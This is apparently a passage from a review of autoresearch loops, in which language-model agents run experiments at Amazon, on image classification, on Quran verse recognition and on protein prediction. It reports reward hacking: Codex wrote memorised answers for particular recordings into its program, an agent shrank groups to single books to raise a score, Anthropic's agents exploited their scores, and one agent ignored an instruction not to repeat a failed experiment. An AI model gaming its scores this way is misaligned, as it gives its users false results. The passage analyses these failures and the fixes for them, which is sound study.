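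Karpathy's rule about ugly code addresses the second question, and so does requiring a minimum gain. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes autoresearch loops that ran for twelve weeks at Amazon on two systems that help recommend books. In the larger system, an experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors, and the loop kept a change only if it raised the best score by more than a set percentage.

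Requiring a minimum gain from each change can rule out small gains that add up. If Karpathy's 11 per cent came from the roughly 20 changes that helped, each contributed about half a per cent on average, and a minimum of 1 per cent might have excluded most of them. One solution is to test small changes in groups and apply the minimum to the group, then undo the changes one at a time to find any that add nothing.

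The agent also has to decide which experiments are worth running. Chandran and colleagues found that their agents gave no more thought to a 15-hour experiment than to a 30-minute one. In the smaller system, one agent spent ten experiments in a row on an idea that hardly improved the results. Another agent tried training for 100 rounds at least six times, although it had been told that this had already failed and not to try it again.

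### Searches that accept only improvements

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that spent about ten weeks designing a network to classify images. The agent tried one change at a time, kept it if accuracy rose, and otherwise reverted to the previous version. The first 42 experiments raised accuracy on a standard set of small images from 69.7 to 95.1 per cent, but the gains were very uneven.

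| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change | Average gain per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 | 5.71 points | 3.8 points |
| 7–13 | 5 | 0.32 points | 0.23 points |
| 14–42 | 6 | 0.17 points | 0.035 points |

The first change added 21.4 points. By the last stage, the average experiment gained about a hundredth as much as in the first stage. But the agent kept proposing similar experiments because it had no instruction to compare the expected gain with the computing time.

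Some of the late gains may also have been luck. A loop like this would keep three of 29 changes on average even if all of them were worthless, and the agent kept six. The researchers' brief suggested repeating experiments with several seeds to see how much the results varied, but the agent never proposed it.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the rule for keeping changes. Suppose a larger network alone lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and a slower learning rate alone lowers accuracy by 0.1, but the two together raise it by 0.5. An agent that tests one change at a time will undo both and never find the combination. A strict noise gate would not help, because it also rejects any change that makes the score worse at first.

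The agent sometimes identified the problem but did not act on it. Near the end, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation of its current design. Safdar and Saadeldin think that failed bold experiments and familiar papers also led it to make small changes. They studied only one run, so they could not test these causes separately.

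The search had stalled, so after the first 42 experiments the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and told it that it could change the code as well as the settings. The share of its experiments that changed code rose from 5 to 76 per cent, and accuracy reached 96.6 per cent. Because several things changed at once, access to the papers may not explain all of the improvement.

At Amazon, Chandran and colleagues automated this kind of intervention. If the best score had risen by less than 8 per cent over five experiments, a second language model suggested a new direction. One suggestion was to stop adjusting the recommendation model and give it better information about which books customers bought together. Over the next three experiments, the share of customers' next purchases that appeared among the top six recommendations rose from 5.48 to 5.98 per cent. It later peaked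 at 6.90 per cent, compared with 3.79 per cent for a system that engineers had tuned by hand for four weeks.

The peak makes the improvement look slightly larger than it was. Averaged over 11 evaluation dates, the final system scored 6.18 per cent, which is still a large gain at 1.63 times the hand-tuned result, compared with 1.82 times at the peak.

### Metrics that the agent does not question

Neither a noise gate nor a new direction helps if the score rewards the wrong thing. Amazon's smaller system sorted millions of books into groups, and its main score measured how similar the books in each group were. Suppose one group contains two detective novels and two cookbooks. If books of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9 and books of different kinds 0.3, the average over all six pairs is 0.5. Splitting the group by kind raises the average to 0.9. A few such splits are useful, but further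 splitting tends to raise the score even when the groups become too small for customers to browse.

The agent found it could raise the score this way, and its smallest groups shrank to single books. Chandran and colleagues limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. None of the 15 runs met all three of the project's criteria, and the researchers concluded that the criteria conflicted. They then solved the problem with a processing step outside the model, which the agent had no way to propose.

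Chandran and colleagues call this failure metric fixation. The agent never checked whether the score was right or the targets were achievable. It was not allowed to change the evaluation, a sensible precaution against cheating, but it could still have reported a problem. Agents do sometimes find problems their score doesn't measure. In the larger system, an agent working on something else found that about 83 per cent of books had no purchase data and so could not appear in the recommendations. It added a way to place them using their descriptions, although nobody had asked for this and it did not raise the score.

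Agents can also respond differently to the same flawed score. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write a program to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited from an imperfect transcript of the recitation. Each agent had three runs, each limited to an hour or 30 experiments. The score combined several kinds of error, so lower was better. The agents could see the correct answers for the recordings.

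| Agent | Experiments per run | Best score in each run | Verse numbers written into the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 12–13 | 0.062–0.088 | 0 in every run |
| Codex | 16–30 | 0.005–0.010 | 19, 39 and 41 |

Both agents developed the same general method. Claude Code then stopped early, while Codex continued and wrote the answers to particular recordings into its program. Two Codex runs scored better than the official answers because the answer key contained two inconsistent entries.

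These gains would pass any noise gate, because the program gives the same memorised answers every time it runs on the same recordings. Only recordings that the agent has not seen can show that part of the gain is worthless, just as only a better judge can show that a policy has trained too long against a reward model.

In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues set aside some recordings for a final test and told the agents about it. They also removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from each other. Codex stopped memorising answers. On the new recordings, its average error in identifying and dividing the verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. Codex did worse than Claude Code only on one recording that was not a recitation, which it failed to reject.

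The agent that had exploited the first score therefore wrote the better general program once the loophole was gone. Because the set-up changed in four ways, the study can't show which change stopped the memorising, and with only three runs each, it can't show that either agent always behaves this way. Every agent's program did at least as well as the one Askarbekuly and colleagues developed by hand over several months. The best made about a tenth as many errors as the handmade program, and the team's application now uses it.

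Anthropic reports similarly mixed results from its own automated researchers, which studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They made good progress on problems with a measurable outcome, but also exploited the scores in ways their designers had not expected. Anthropic concludes that the main difficulty is now designing measures that agents can keep improving without overfitting (fitting the particular test instead of the general problem).

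A loop can let agents improve a method on a small part of the problem and then test it on the rest. Gao, Fang and Zitnik had a team of agents improve a program that predicts how mutations affect proteins, using data from a single experiment. They then froze the program and applied it to all 217 experiments in a public collection. The average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the mutations rose from 0.657 to 0.700. The agents' score counted only the rankings, so they had no reason to reduce the average squared error of the predictions, and it did not improve.
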